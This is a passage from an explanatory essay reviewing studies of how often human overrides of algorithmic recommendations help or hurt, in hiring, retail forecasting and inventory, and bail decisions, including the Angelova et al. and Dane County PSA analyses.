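In the researchers' model, a manager ranks applicants by

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is how good the applicant would be for the company, and *b* is anything else the manager responds to, such as a shared hobby or a false impression from an interview. The weight *k* is 0 for a manager who cares only about the company's interest and makes no such mistakes, and it rises towards 1 as bias or error influences her more. Nobody sees *a* directly, so the manager estimates it from the color and her private information.

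A manager with *k* = 0 hires a yellow applicant over a green one only if her private information outweighs the color. Better information leads her to make more of these exceptions and better hires. A higher *k* also leads to more exceptions, but to worse hires.

1. If useful private information were the only reason for exceptions, managers who made more of them would hire people who stayed longer.
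2. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.
3. So useful private information is not the only reason.

The evidence for the second step comes from 91,319 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week, given an average completed stay of 116 days. When the researchers also controlled for the makeup of the applicant pool, the estimate was 5.6% and barely statistically significant. Hires' length of stay differed by about 15% between managers at the 10th and 90th percentiles for exceptions.

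A comparison between locations supports the same conclusion. Introducing the test lengthened hires' stays in the job by about 26% where managers made exceptions at an average rate, but by only about 10% where that rate was one standard deviation higher.

This argument mostly avoids the selective labels problem because it compares some managers' hires with other managers' hires, all of whom have a recorded length of stay. But it works only if the managers chose from similar applicants, much as contraction works only if judges hear similar cases.

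### Whether the managers had similar applicants

Applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, so exceptions and short stays could go together without one causing the other. For example, an unpleasant workplace might both attract careless managers and drive employees away. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same location, which was possible because nearly all the hires were at locations with more than one manager. They also held constant the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of colors. A manager might still get a weak set of greens one month and sensibly turn to the yellows. But the average manager hired from 18 pools, so such bad luck should mostly even out unless one manager at a location regularly received the weaker applicants.

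A harder problem is that the data don't record job offers. A manager who offered jobs to every green applicant and was turned down by all of them looks the same as one who ignored them. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which accounted for 84% of hires, and the result held. Green applicants could have turned down offers in those pools too, but managers would less often have run out of green applicants.

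The most direct check compares how long passed-over greens stayed, once the company hired them in a later month, with how long the lower-scoring people hired ahead of them stayed. If the manager had known something good about the applicants she hired first, they should have stayed longer. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired before them from the same pool, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The difference was much clearer for reds, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds hired first and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

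The selective labels problem recurs here on a small scale, because the company eventually hired these greens and the ones it never hired may have been worse. Someone who will still take the job a month later may also have few alternatives, which is a reason to stay. Hoffman and colleagues found that delays in hiring were unrelated to the quality of the worker, which largely addresses the concern about delay but not the one about greens who were never hired.

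The evidence against hiring reds is much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows. Reds chosen by managers who made many exceptions left sooner than reds chosen by managers who made few, but greens and yellows stayed about as long under either kind of manager. Perhaps managers who made few exceptions hired a red only when they had a good reason.

### Whether managers wanted people who stay

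At the six companies that recorded output per hour, covering about a quarter of the hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who were, if anything, slightly slower. The estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny advantage in speed, so faster work is unlikely to make up for these hires' shorter stays. Employers might also want other things, but speed is most of what they want in a job that consists of one repeated task.

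The managers also had their own targets. Someone at the company that sold the test told the researchers that recruiters always have a number of jobs to fill, perhaps 20 by the first of March, and often a target for how many hires stay for some short period, such as 90 days. With a week to go, a manager may well prefer an applicant rated red who can start on Monday. The model would classify that choice as bias, which is somewhat unfair if the employer also needed the job filled. But the choice would still be poor evidence that the manager had private information about who would stay.

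### Skilled managers among the rest

The result is a tendency across managers, so some who made many exceptions may still have chosen well. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that limiting discretion could be bad for managers who have valuable private information. They also compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so they can't show that making none would be best. They point to later theoretical work by the economist Alexander Frankel, who found conditions under which the best policy is to cap the number of exceptions.

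They conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information." This leaves open whether a manager's opinion contains information the test lacks, but it undermines the belief that managers who use their discretion freely generally use it well.

The finding also may not apply to all hiring. These HR managers generally did not supervise the people they chose, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that a manager's impressions are more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks, and they cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific grant proposals detected quality that résumés and other measurable facts did not reveal.

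### Résumé screeners

Most of the later evidence comes from skilled jobs, but it concerns an earlier stage of hiring, when someone reads résumés and decides whom to interview. A screener at this stage has hardly any private information, because she sees the same document as the algorithm and has not met the applicant. She may also read it quickly. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study of recruiters for software jobs who spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

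Cowgill tested his theory of noisy screeners in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overruled experienced screeners at random, so some applicants whom a screener would have rejected got interviews. The company could then see how they did, which an employer normally can't.

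The interviewers did not know how anyone had been selected. Applicants picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than those picked by both the algorithm and the screener. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Among the algorithm's choices, then, a screener's approval was if anything a sign of a weaker applicant. When Cowgill used both judgments to predict interview results, the algorithm's received nearly all the weight, and he found no group of applicants for whom the screeners' judgment was the better predictor.

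The screeners seem to have misjudged how much a few familiar facts mattered. A simple formula that adds up weighted facts from the résumé could reproduce 70% to 90% of the algorithm's gain in productivity. The benefit came from applicants without the usual advantages, such as a well-known college, a referral or previous experience. Cowgill also found that the algorithm's advantage came partly from picking people with better soft skills, such as leadership and cultural fit, where one might have expected a human reader to do better.

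Even so, the screeners in the main comparison made their choices without seeing the algorithm's, so they were not overriding it. When Cowgill told screeners what the algorithm had concluded, they deferred to it. His experiment is therefore strong evidence about unaided judgment, but it includes almost no deliberate overrides to evaluate.

Li and colleagues studied how a Fortune 500 company decided whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They wanted to measure whether each applicant would be hired if interviewed, but they had no such data for applicants the company had not interviewed. They used three methods to deal with the missing data.

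Among applicants who were interviewed, those with high algorithm scores were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. Applicants whom a human recruiter would have favored more strongly were slightly less likely to be hired, though this relationship was close to zero.

They then weighted the interviewed applicants to represent the whole applicant pool. They estimated that the company would have hired 32% of the applicants selected by a conventional algorithm, compared with 10% of those selected by recruiters. Weighting relies on a missing-at-random assumption, which is more plausible for someone reading a résumé than for a judge who sees the defendant in person.

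The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were stricter than others, which allowed a partial test of whether screeners could spot quality that the records miss. If they could, applicants who got past a strict screener should have done better than those who got past a lenient one, but they did no better.

The company's later interviewers decide who is hired, and they could share the screeners' prejudices or have different ones. For the small number of employees with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to success than a model of the recruiters' choices was. This result is reassuring, though these employees are a highly selected group.

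Li and colleagues also built a second algorithm, which favors applicants about whom its predictions are most uncertain, to learn how such people turn out. The company would have hired 27% of the applicants this algorithm selected, nearly as many as with the conventional algorithm, but the two algorithms selected very different people. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' selections, 4.2% of the conventional algorithm's and 24.3% of the second algorithm's. Recruiters would therefore be correcting different errors depending on which algorithm they overrode.

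Overrides of newer hiring systems may be rare. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports on two University of Washington studies in which people followed biased advice about nine times in ten. That rate doesn't measure how often people are right when they disagree. But Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a reason to think that rare overrides may also be poorly informed. In his model, a better algorithm gives recruiters less incentive to pay attention, so an employer could end up with worse decisions. Recruiters who have stopped reading résumés closely won't have much to base an override on.

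### Sales forecasts

Some commercial overrides are far easier to judge because both the original forecast and the override can be checked against the same sales figure. Suppose a company's software forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580. The software was wrong by 20 units and the planner by 70.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a national retailer and three manufacturers, which made pharmaceuticals, food and household cleaning products. At each company, software projected a product's sales from its past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then reviewed the projections and changed some to account for factors missing from the software's data, such as a coming promotion.

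*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that planners at the three manufacturers reduced forecast error by an average of 3.6 percentage points. This is a modest gain for the work involved, since the pharmaceutical company alone held 17 review meetings a month. The effect on accuracy differed greatly depending on whether planners raised or lowered a forecast, as *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes in detail.

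| Adjustments at the three manufacturers | Number | Average error of the software | Average error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Forecast raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |

Lowering a forecast helped enormously, and raising one did harm on average. The typical raised forecast did get slightly better, with the median error falling from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of wildly hopeful adjustments must have caused most of the damage. If the manufacturers had permitted only downward adjustments, the average error across all these forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points. (Fildes and Goodwin say over 20, but that appears to be the gain on the lowered forecasts alone.)

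Larger adjustments were also more often in the right direction. When planners made a larger-than-usual increase, sales exceeded the software's forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases, which is little better than chance. Larger decreases were in the right direction 79% of the time and smaller ones 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make big changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if a big change goes wrong. Many of the small changes looked like tinkering. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and accept the rest unchanged.

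They attribute the trouble with increases to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. The data don't fit well with the alternative explanation that planners were right about a promotion but wrong about the month. After planners adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, up or down, any increase they made to the next period's forecast was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time.

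Part of the difference might come from the sales records, which leave out demand the company couldn't meet. If a planner lowers a forecast, the company may make less of the product and run out, and sales will then be low partly because the forecast was low. A forecast that is too high can't make customers buy the surplus, so this effect would make only downward adjustments look more accurate than they were. It seems unlikely to account for a 20-point gain, though.

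It is also unclear how much of the planners' success came from private information. For products whose forecasts they lowered, the software's average error was 46.9%, while repeating the last period's sales would have given an error of 41.4%. So planners were sometimes correcting poor forecasts that a slightly better program could have avoided. But they reduced the error to 26.6%, so they probably knew something beyond the latest sales figure. They also neglected information they had, since past sales and past mistakes could partly predict the errors in their final forecasts.

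When the retailer's forecasters raised the software's forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the busiest weeks, so they might change 500 to 550 without believing that customers would buy 550. Much as in a threshold disagreement in bail, they could accept the software's estimate of likely demand and still want more protection against running out. Scoring them on forecast accuracy was therefore unfair, as Fildes and Goodwin acknowledge. However, the forecasters had not worked out how much protection was worth paying for, and they called the adjusted figure a forecast, which could easily mislead a colleague.

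### Store orders

Supermarket managers who change an automated order can have a similar justification. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 product-store combinations at five branches of one chain. The system recommended orders that would keep its own measure of costs low. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, in ways that depended on factors such as shelf space and case size relative to average sales.

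These changes made sense. The managers appear to have allowed for two things the system left out, the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves and the extra sales a store can make by keeping its shelves better stocked. The overrides therefore carried useful information, but mainly about what the store needed rather than about future demand.

The researchers then wrote a rule that imitated the managers' changes. It outperformed the managers, spreading the work more evenly while holding about the same amount of stock. The managers, like the intensive-care doctors whom APACHE-III overtook, kept their advantage only until someone put what they knew into a formula. Here the researchers drew that knowledge from the overrides themselves, which suggests that a company can benefit from recording overrides even if it later stops allowing them.

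### Merchants' stock decisions

The strongest commercial evidence comes from two experiments on merchants who manage stock for sellers of vehicle and spare parts, which had opposite results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. Overrides lowered profitability for products whose sales were stable or declining but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

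Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a different arrangement, in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the products left to the software had similar margins, stock and supplier size to the others beforehand.

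When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the gross margin each had earned the year before, the top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain from merchants' adjustments and the top fifth for nearly all of it. Adjustments made no clear difference to many of the other products and slightly reduced profits on some of the low earners. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for roughly 80% of established products, among high and low earners alike. They seem to have taken more care where more money was at stake. Adjustments again worked well for growing products, although there were only 521 of them. They cut the average squared error of those forecasts by more than half but left it almost unchanged for established products.

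The researchers also worked out how much noise the merchants added in the course of being helpful. Let *ε* be the software's error and *η* the merchant's adjustment, so that the final error is *ε* + *η*. Its variance is

var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The middle term is positive because the adjustments vary from product to product. The last term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Forecast errors become less variable only if this correction outweighs the added variation, which requires cov(*ε*, *η*) to be below −½ var(*η*). Even a merchant with real private information can make adjustments that don't meet this condition.

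These merchants passed the test because their adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance but removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,768. Kesavan and colleagues attribute the correction to private information, but some of it could equally come from better use of sales figures that the software also had. The calculation shows only that the merchants tended to offset the software's errors, not how they knew to do so.

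Overrides may have lost money in 2020 and made money in 2025 because merchants stepped in at different points. In the later experiment, they corrected the prediction, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to order based on it. That would let merchants contribute what they knew about demand without balancing storage costs against lost sales. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements, and the products, the merchants or the quality of the software could also explain the difference. Results were consistent across both experiments for growing products, which have a short sales history for software to learn from.

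### When nearly every outcome is on record

Overrides had better results in these commercial studies than in hiring. Planners improved forecasts at three of four companies, supermarket managers accounted for costs the ordering system had ignored, and merchants raised profits in one experiment but lowered them in another. In hiring, frequent exceptions to test recommendations were associated with employees leaving sooner, and the algorithms outperformed the screeners.

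Missing outcomes in hiring don't seem to be the main reason for the contrast, although some ways of filling them in do count private information against the person who has it. Cowgill's experiment filled them in by random selection, and its results were the worst of all for human judgment. The forecasting data, where outcomes are observed, also contain many bad overrides.

A likelier explanation is that the commercial software had so little information. A program that projects past sales forward doesn't account for a promotion that starts on Monday, so every few weeks a planner may know something decisive that the program leaves out. The hiring test used up to an hour of an applicant's answers, and the résumé algorithms had almost all the information the screener had. Planners also find out within a month whether they were right, whereas an HR manager may never hear how a hire worked out.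 Feedback alone is not enough, though. Fildes and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people kept adjusting forecasts while a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

With complete records, a company can find out which overrides are worth having. A manufacturer can see that its planners' small increases are close to useless and ask for a written reason before accepting one. A parts chain can have its merchants concentrate on new products and the biggest earners. The employers in Hoffman and colleagues' study could see how long every yellow and red hire had stayed, but they had no such record for most of the green applicants their managers passed over.

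## Bail judges compared with the algorithm at the same release rate

Courts can't know how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released, just as employers can't know how the applicants they reject would have performed. But many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how good judges' overrides are. The judges they studied saw an algorithm's recommendation when they decided, unlike the judges in the New York study.

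The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted use of the algorithm. The court runs day and night and judges rotate through its shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on when the police bring him in. Among defendants who arrived in the same kind of shift at around the same time, the assignment was close to random.

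The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. Because the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, this comes to roughly ten detentions and nine releases against its advice in every 100 cases. As a group, the judges released 83% of defendants, compared with about 84% for the algorithm. They resembled the judge in the example of the hundred defendants, who released as many people as the algorithm but swapped ten of them for ten others. Individual judges' release rates varied much more, from just above 70% to over 95%.

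They weren't ignoring the algorithm. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

### What the averages suggest

In the study, 15.9% of released defendants offended, meaning they missed court or were arrested again. Those released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to offend than those released in line with the recommendation. These averages imply offense rates of about 29% and 14%, respectively.

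In each 100 cases, then, the judges released about nine people with a 29% risk and detained about ten whom the algorithm considered safe. For that exchange to reduce offending, the ten would have had to offend at a rate of about 27% if released, nearly twice the rate of the low-scoring people whom the judges did release. This could be true, as it was in the example of the hundred defendants, but only if the judges were very good at spotting danger that the score doesn't reflect.

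Court records alone can't show what share of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. The share could be anywhere from 0%, if all of the detained defendants would have offended, to 98%, if none would have. Angelova and colleagues report this range to show how little an analyst can learn without using the random assignment.

### How the extrapolation works

A judge's ΔM is her misconduct rate minus the algorithm's at the same release rate. Her rate is on record, so only the algorithm's is unknown.

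An algorithm with a cutoff releases every defendant whose predicted risk is at or below it, so its misconduct rate is the average misconduct risk of those defendants. Because cases are randomly assigned, this average is the same in every judge's caseload. If a judge released all of those defendants, researchers could observe the average directly, whatever she did with defendants above the cutoff. Few judges release all of them, but many come close, so the researchers extrapolate to estimate the average.

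1. Choose a score cutoff and set aside the defendants above it.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of the remaining defendants she released, and what share of those she released went on to offend. Adjust both for the shift and time of the hearing.
3. Plot each judge as a dot, with her release rate along the bottom and her misconduct rate up the side. Fit a straight line, giving more weight to judges whose misconduct rates are measured more precisely.
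4. Read off the height of the line at a release rate of 100%. This is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at that cutoff.
5. Repeat for other cutoffs, so that the algorithm's release rate runs from just under 70% to 100%, and join up the results.
6. Compare each judge with the algorithm's estimated rate at her own release rate.

The numbers in this example are invented. The strict and lenient judges from the earlier example share a courthouse with two colleagues, Judge A and Judge B. Each of the four sees 100 defendants with the same mix of risk, and the algorithm would release 80 of each judge's 100. The table covers only those 80.

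| | Released, of the 80 | Release rate | Offended | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict judge** | 70 | 87.5% | 7 | 10.0% |
| **Judge A** | 74 | 92.5% | 7 | 9.5% |
| **Judge B** | 74 | 92.5% | 10 | 13.5% |
| **Lenient judge** | 78 | 97.5% | 10 | 12.8% |

The best-fitting line rises by 0.28 points of misconduct for each extra point of release and reaches 13.6% at 100% release. This is the estimate for the algorithm, and it is close to the true figure in this example, 11 of 80, or 13.75%. The strict judge's misconduct rate across all the people she released was 11.25%, so the estimated ΔM is −2.3 points, compared with a true value of −2.5.

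The lenient judge's records alone put the algorithm's rate between 12.5% and 15%. The line gives a single number instead, but this assumes that the trend among the four judges continues over the last stretch, where there are no judges.

### Judges who are not equally skilled

Studies that use random assignment to judges usually assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would, plus some others. Under this assumption, two judges with the same release rate must release the same people and so have the same misconduct rate. Judges A and B violate this assumption because they each release 74 people, but three more of the people released by B offend.

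Monotonicity in effect requires all judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct, which would be an odd assumption in a study of how much their skill differs. Contraction needed a similar assumption. The judges clearly violate monotonicity. At the same release rate, a judge at the 90th percentile for misconduct had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than a judge at the 10th. Misconduct also did not rise with leniency across judges, as it should if lenient judges released everyone the strict judges would, plus some riskier people.

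The extrapolation can work despite these differences because it uses only the average trend. A judge who released everyone would have no choices to get right or wrong, so skill makes no difference at a 100% release rate and the dots must meet there, however scattered they are at lower rates.

Differences in skill could still bias the estimate if they were correlated with leniency. If lenient judges were better at choosing whom to release, the defendants they released would have low misconduct rates for that reason. The line would then be too flat and would give too low a misconduct rate at 100% release, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. The data do show a flat line. The researchers found good judges spread evenly across the range of release rates, which is reassuring, but they identified those judges using the same extrapolation.

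### Nine judges in ten

The line gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% (standard error 0.8 percentage points) if the court had followed the algorithm's own cutoff, and 14.7% (standard error 1.0) if it had released everybody. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate and found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or 15% of the average misconduct rate.

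The researchers then asked how many judges did worse than the algorithm. Some judges heard few cases, so simply counting the dots above and below the algorithm's curve would be misleading. For example, a judge who released 125 people might have a misconduct rate 1 point below the algorithm's. Chance alone could easily move her rate by 3 points, and most of her colleagues did worse than the algorithm, so she was probably lucky. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how much judges truly differ and used that estimate to decide how far to move each noisy result toward the average.

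After the correction, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The uncorrected share doing worse was substantially lower. The correction assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, but a method without that assumption found that 92% did worse.

The differences between judges also lasted. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers split the period in half and used each judge's performance in the earlier half to predict the later half. A judge predicted to be 1 point worse than the algorithm turned out 0.69 points worse on average. If the differences had been luck, earlier performance would not have predicted later performance.

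Judges who overrode the algorithm more often were not noticeably worse, unlike the HR managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study. A court therefore couldn't identify its weaker judges by counting overrides. It might struggle to identify them at all, because the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to say with confidence whether they do better or worse than the algorithm. Still, it seems fairly clear that some judges do better. Those whom the researchers classed as more skilled had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, with a standard error of 0.7, and they appear to have made better use of private information.

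### Worse than choosing at random?

An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a rule that releases defendants at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90% figure because it has a standard error of 14 points and depends entirely on the estimated misconduct rate if everyone were released. A random selection of defendants has the same misconduct rate as all defendants together.

If 15.9% of released defendants offended and, on that estimate, 14.7% of all defendants would have if released, then only about 9% of the detained ones would have offended. This is strange, because it means the judges jailed safer people than they released, even though people with the highest scores were heavily overrepresented among the detained. The researchers also tried a line that gives more weight to the most lenient judges, which put the rate for all defendants at 13.5%. On that estimate, only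 about 2% of detained defendants would have offended, which is very hard to believe.

These implied rates are imprecise, because a 1-point error in the rate for all defendants becomes a 6-point error for the detained minority. But they suggest that the line may be somewhat too low at the far end. If instead detained people would have offended as often as released people with the same recommendation, about 20% of the detained and nearly 17% of all defendants would have offended. The average judge would still do about 1.5 points worse than the algorithm, but slightly better than chance.

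I would not rely on the comparison with a coin toss. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is stronger, because it depends on cutoffs that require less extrapolation. At the lower cutoffs, at least one judge usually released every defendant below the cutoff. In another check, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

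The researchers also estimate that the court could release all defendants and lower the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of people who offend would still rise, from about 13 to nearly 15 in every 100 cases, because more people would be released. The policy would free about 1,950 more people a year, which the researchers value at $58 million in earnings and government benefits. A more modest proposal, to keep each judge's release rate and let the algorithm choose whom to release, would prevent about 300 offenses a year and save an estimated $2.8 million.

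### Whether the judges wanted something else

ΔM measures the judges' skill only if they cared solely about misconduct. The law there requires this, and judges are told explicitly that other aims don't count, but some may have pursued them anyway.

Some judges may have cared more about serious crime than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

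A trade-off between racial fairness and preventing misconduct can't explain the judges' poor results. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to offend, but judges with smaller gaps also tended to predict misconduct better.

The researchers also compared judges with the algorithm within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, in case judges were favoring some kinds of defendant. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This comparison can't detect mercy toward particular people within a group, such as a defendant who is the only carer for a child. A judge who released such people would look unskilled in the data, even though many would approve of her decisions. The law here forbids releasing people for that reason, and her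 overrides would still add no information about misconduct, which is what the study set out to measure.

Money bail is a more awkward problem. Judges often set an amount, and the defendant typically had to pay a tenth of it to go free. The study counts him as released if he paid and detained if he did not. A defendant with a low score who couldn't raise the deposit therefore appears as an override toward detention, even if the judge expected him to pay. Angelova and colleagues treat misjudging what a defendant can afford as one way judges go wrong. That is fair when assessing the whole system, but it means some overrides reflect poverty more than the judge's view of risk.

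### Decisions made before the hearing

Judges in this city usually decided from the written report, before speaking to anyone. The hearing that followed generally lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, and the judge typically asked him no questions. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders offered only perfunctory information.

The pretrial report contains nearly everything the judge knew, which made the judges' decisions easier to study but also meant that judges had few chances to find a decisive fact the algorithm had missed. Pretrial officers noted an aggravating factor in about 10% of cases, most often a perceived threat to the community. They recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

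The 90% figure describes hurried decisions by judges with little private information, so it is not a reliable guide to every court that uses a risk score. A judge who questions defendants and hears from both lawyers might do better than these judges did, or worse, because a longer hearing exposes her to more demeanor and small talk as well as more facts.

The algorithm only adds up points, so its sophistication explains little of the judges' poor performance. A machine-learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

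Every judge in the study saw the score, so the study can't show whether the score helped them. A court would have to withhold the score in some cases to find out.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from 2017 to 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American risk tools. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight or so facts about criminal history to produce six-point scores for the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A separate formula combines these with local considerations and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

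The randomization was simple, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and other staff calculated the PSA for all of them. If the number was even, they gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. If it was odd, the judge decided without it. (The decision-makers were court commissioners, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, but the studies call them judges.)

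These judges had more information about each case than the ones in the mid-Atlantic city. They held live hearings and always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defense lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the community, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the incident or the criminal record.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. It uses outcomes for 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial, about 40% of the trial's cases. The researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

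| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| **Both chose a signature bond** | 510 | 543 |
| **Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail** | 195 | 162 |
| **Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond** | 89 | 70 |
| **Both chose cash bail** | 149 | 173 |
| **Total** | 943 | 948 |

Only the right-hand column contains overrides. Judges who saw the PSA rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. These rates are close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city, even though the courts and the tools were different.

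Seeing the PSA reduced judges' disagreement with it from 30% of cases to 24.5%. The share of people given cash bail hardly changed, staying at about 25% to 26%.

### Judges with and without the score

Because of the selective labels problem, an analyst can't count how often cash bail was unnecessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the analyst can still measure how much the PSA changed that number.

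Random assignment means that both groups contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond, apart from chance. Each of them received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was unnecessary. So

unnecessary cash bail + correct signature bonds = the same total in both groups

If correct signature bonds go up by 1 point, unnecessary cash bail must go down by 1 point. The correct signature bonds are on record.

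In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not have the PSA, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge did. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points with the PSA. The opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by a new crime, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes reduced the share of wrong decisions by just under 2 percentage points.

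That difference could easily be due to chance, which in samples of this size could move it by about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and found no significant effect, overall or for any group by race or sex. When they looked separately at recommendations for cash bail and for signature bonds, they found no sign that seeing the PSA made judges better at knowing when to reject them. However, the trial was too small to rule out a useful improvement of a few points from the PSA.

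The method avoids extrapolation but has its own assumptions. The PSA must affect what defendants do only through the judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond. This would fail if judges who saw a high score also ordered drug tests or monitoring, conditions the analysis leaves out. A judge's decision must also not depend on whether the judge saw the PSA in earlier cases. A judge who reads the printout in every other case might learn its logic and apply it to the rest, which would make the two columns too similar. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the estimated effect could change if the cases were divided among judges differently.

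### The algorithm alone

No one in Dane County received a decision from the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds on how it would have performed. They found that it would have imposed considerably more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did.

In the table, 162 people whose judge saw the PSA received a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, and 70 received cash bail when it recommended a signature bond. In the worst case for the judges, all 70 would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Following the PSA would still have led to more unnecessary cash bail if more than 70 of the 162 stayed out of trouble. Across all the people given signature bonds, about seven in ten did.

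Whether the PSA alone is worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes, the judges were clearly preferable if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, we can't tell from the data which was better. In an earlier, 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. They found no weighting at which the PSA alone was clearly better than the judges.

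The result for violent crime follows almost entirely from the rates of cash bail and new violent crime. Only about 5% of people in the study committed a new violent crime, so a rule that sets cash bail for 35% of people, as the PSA's recommendations would, must set it unnecessarily for at least about 30%. Judges who set it for 26% can't do so unnecessarily for more than 26%, even if they choose people at random.

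The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an older open language model, asking it to choose between cash bail and release from the facts the PSA uses. It too was harsher than the judges and chose unnecessary cash bail more often. The model was not given a police account or told how much risk was acceptable, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

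### Why the conclusions differ

Angelova and colleagues found that nearly all judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. The other study found that the algorithm alone would do worse than the judges, but it didn't hold the release rate fixed, so both findings can be true.

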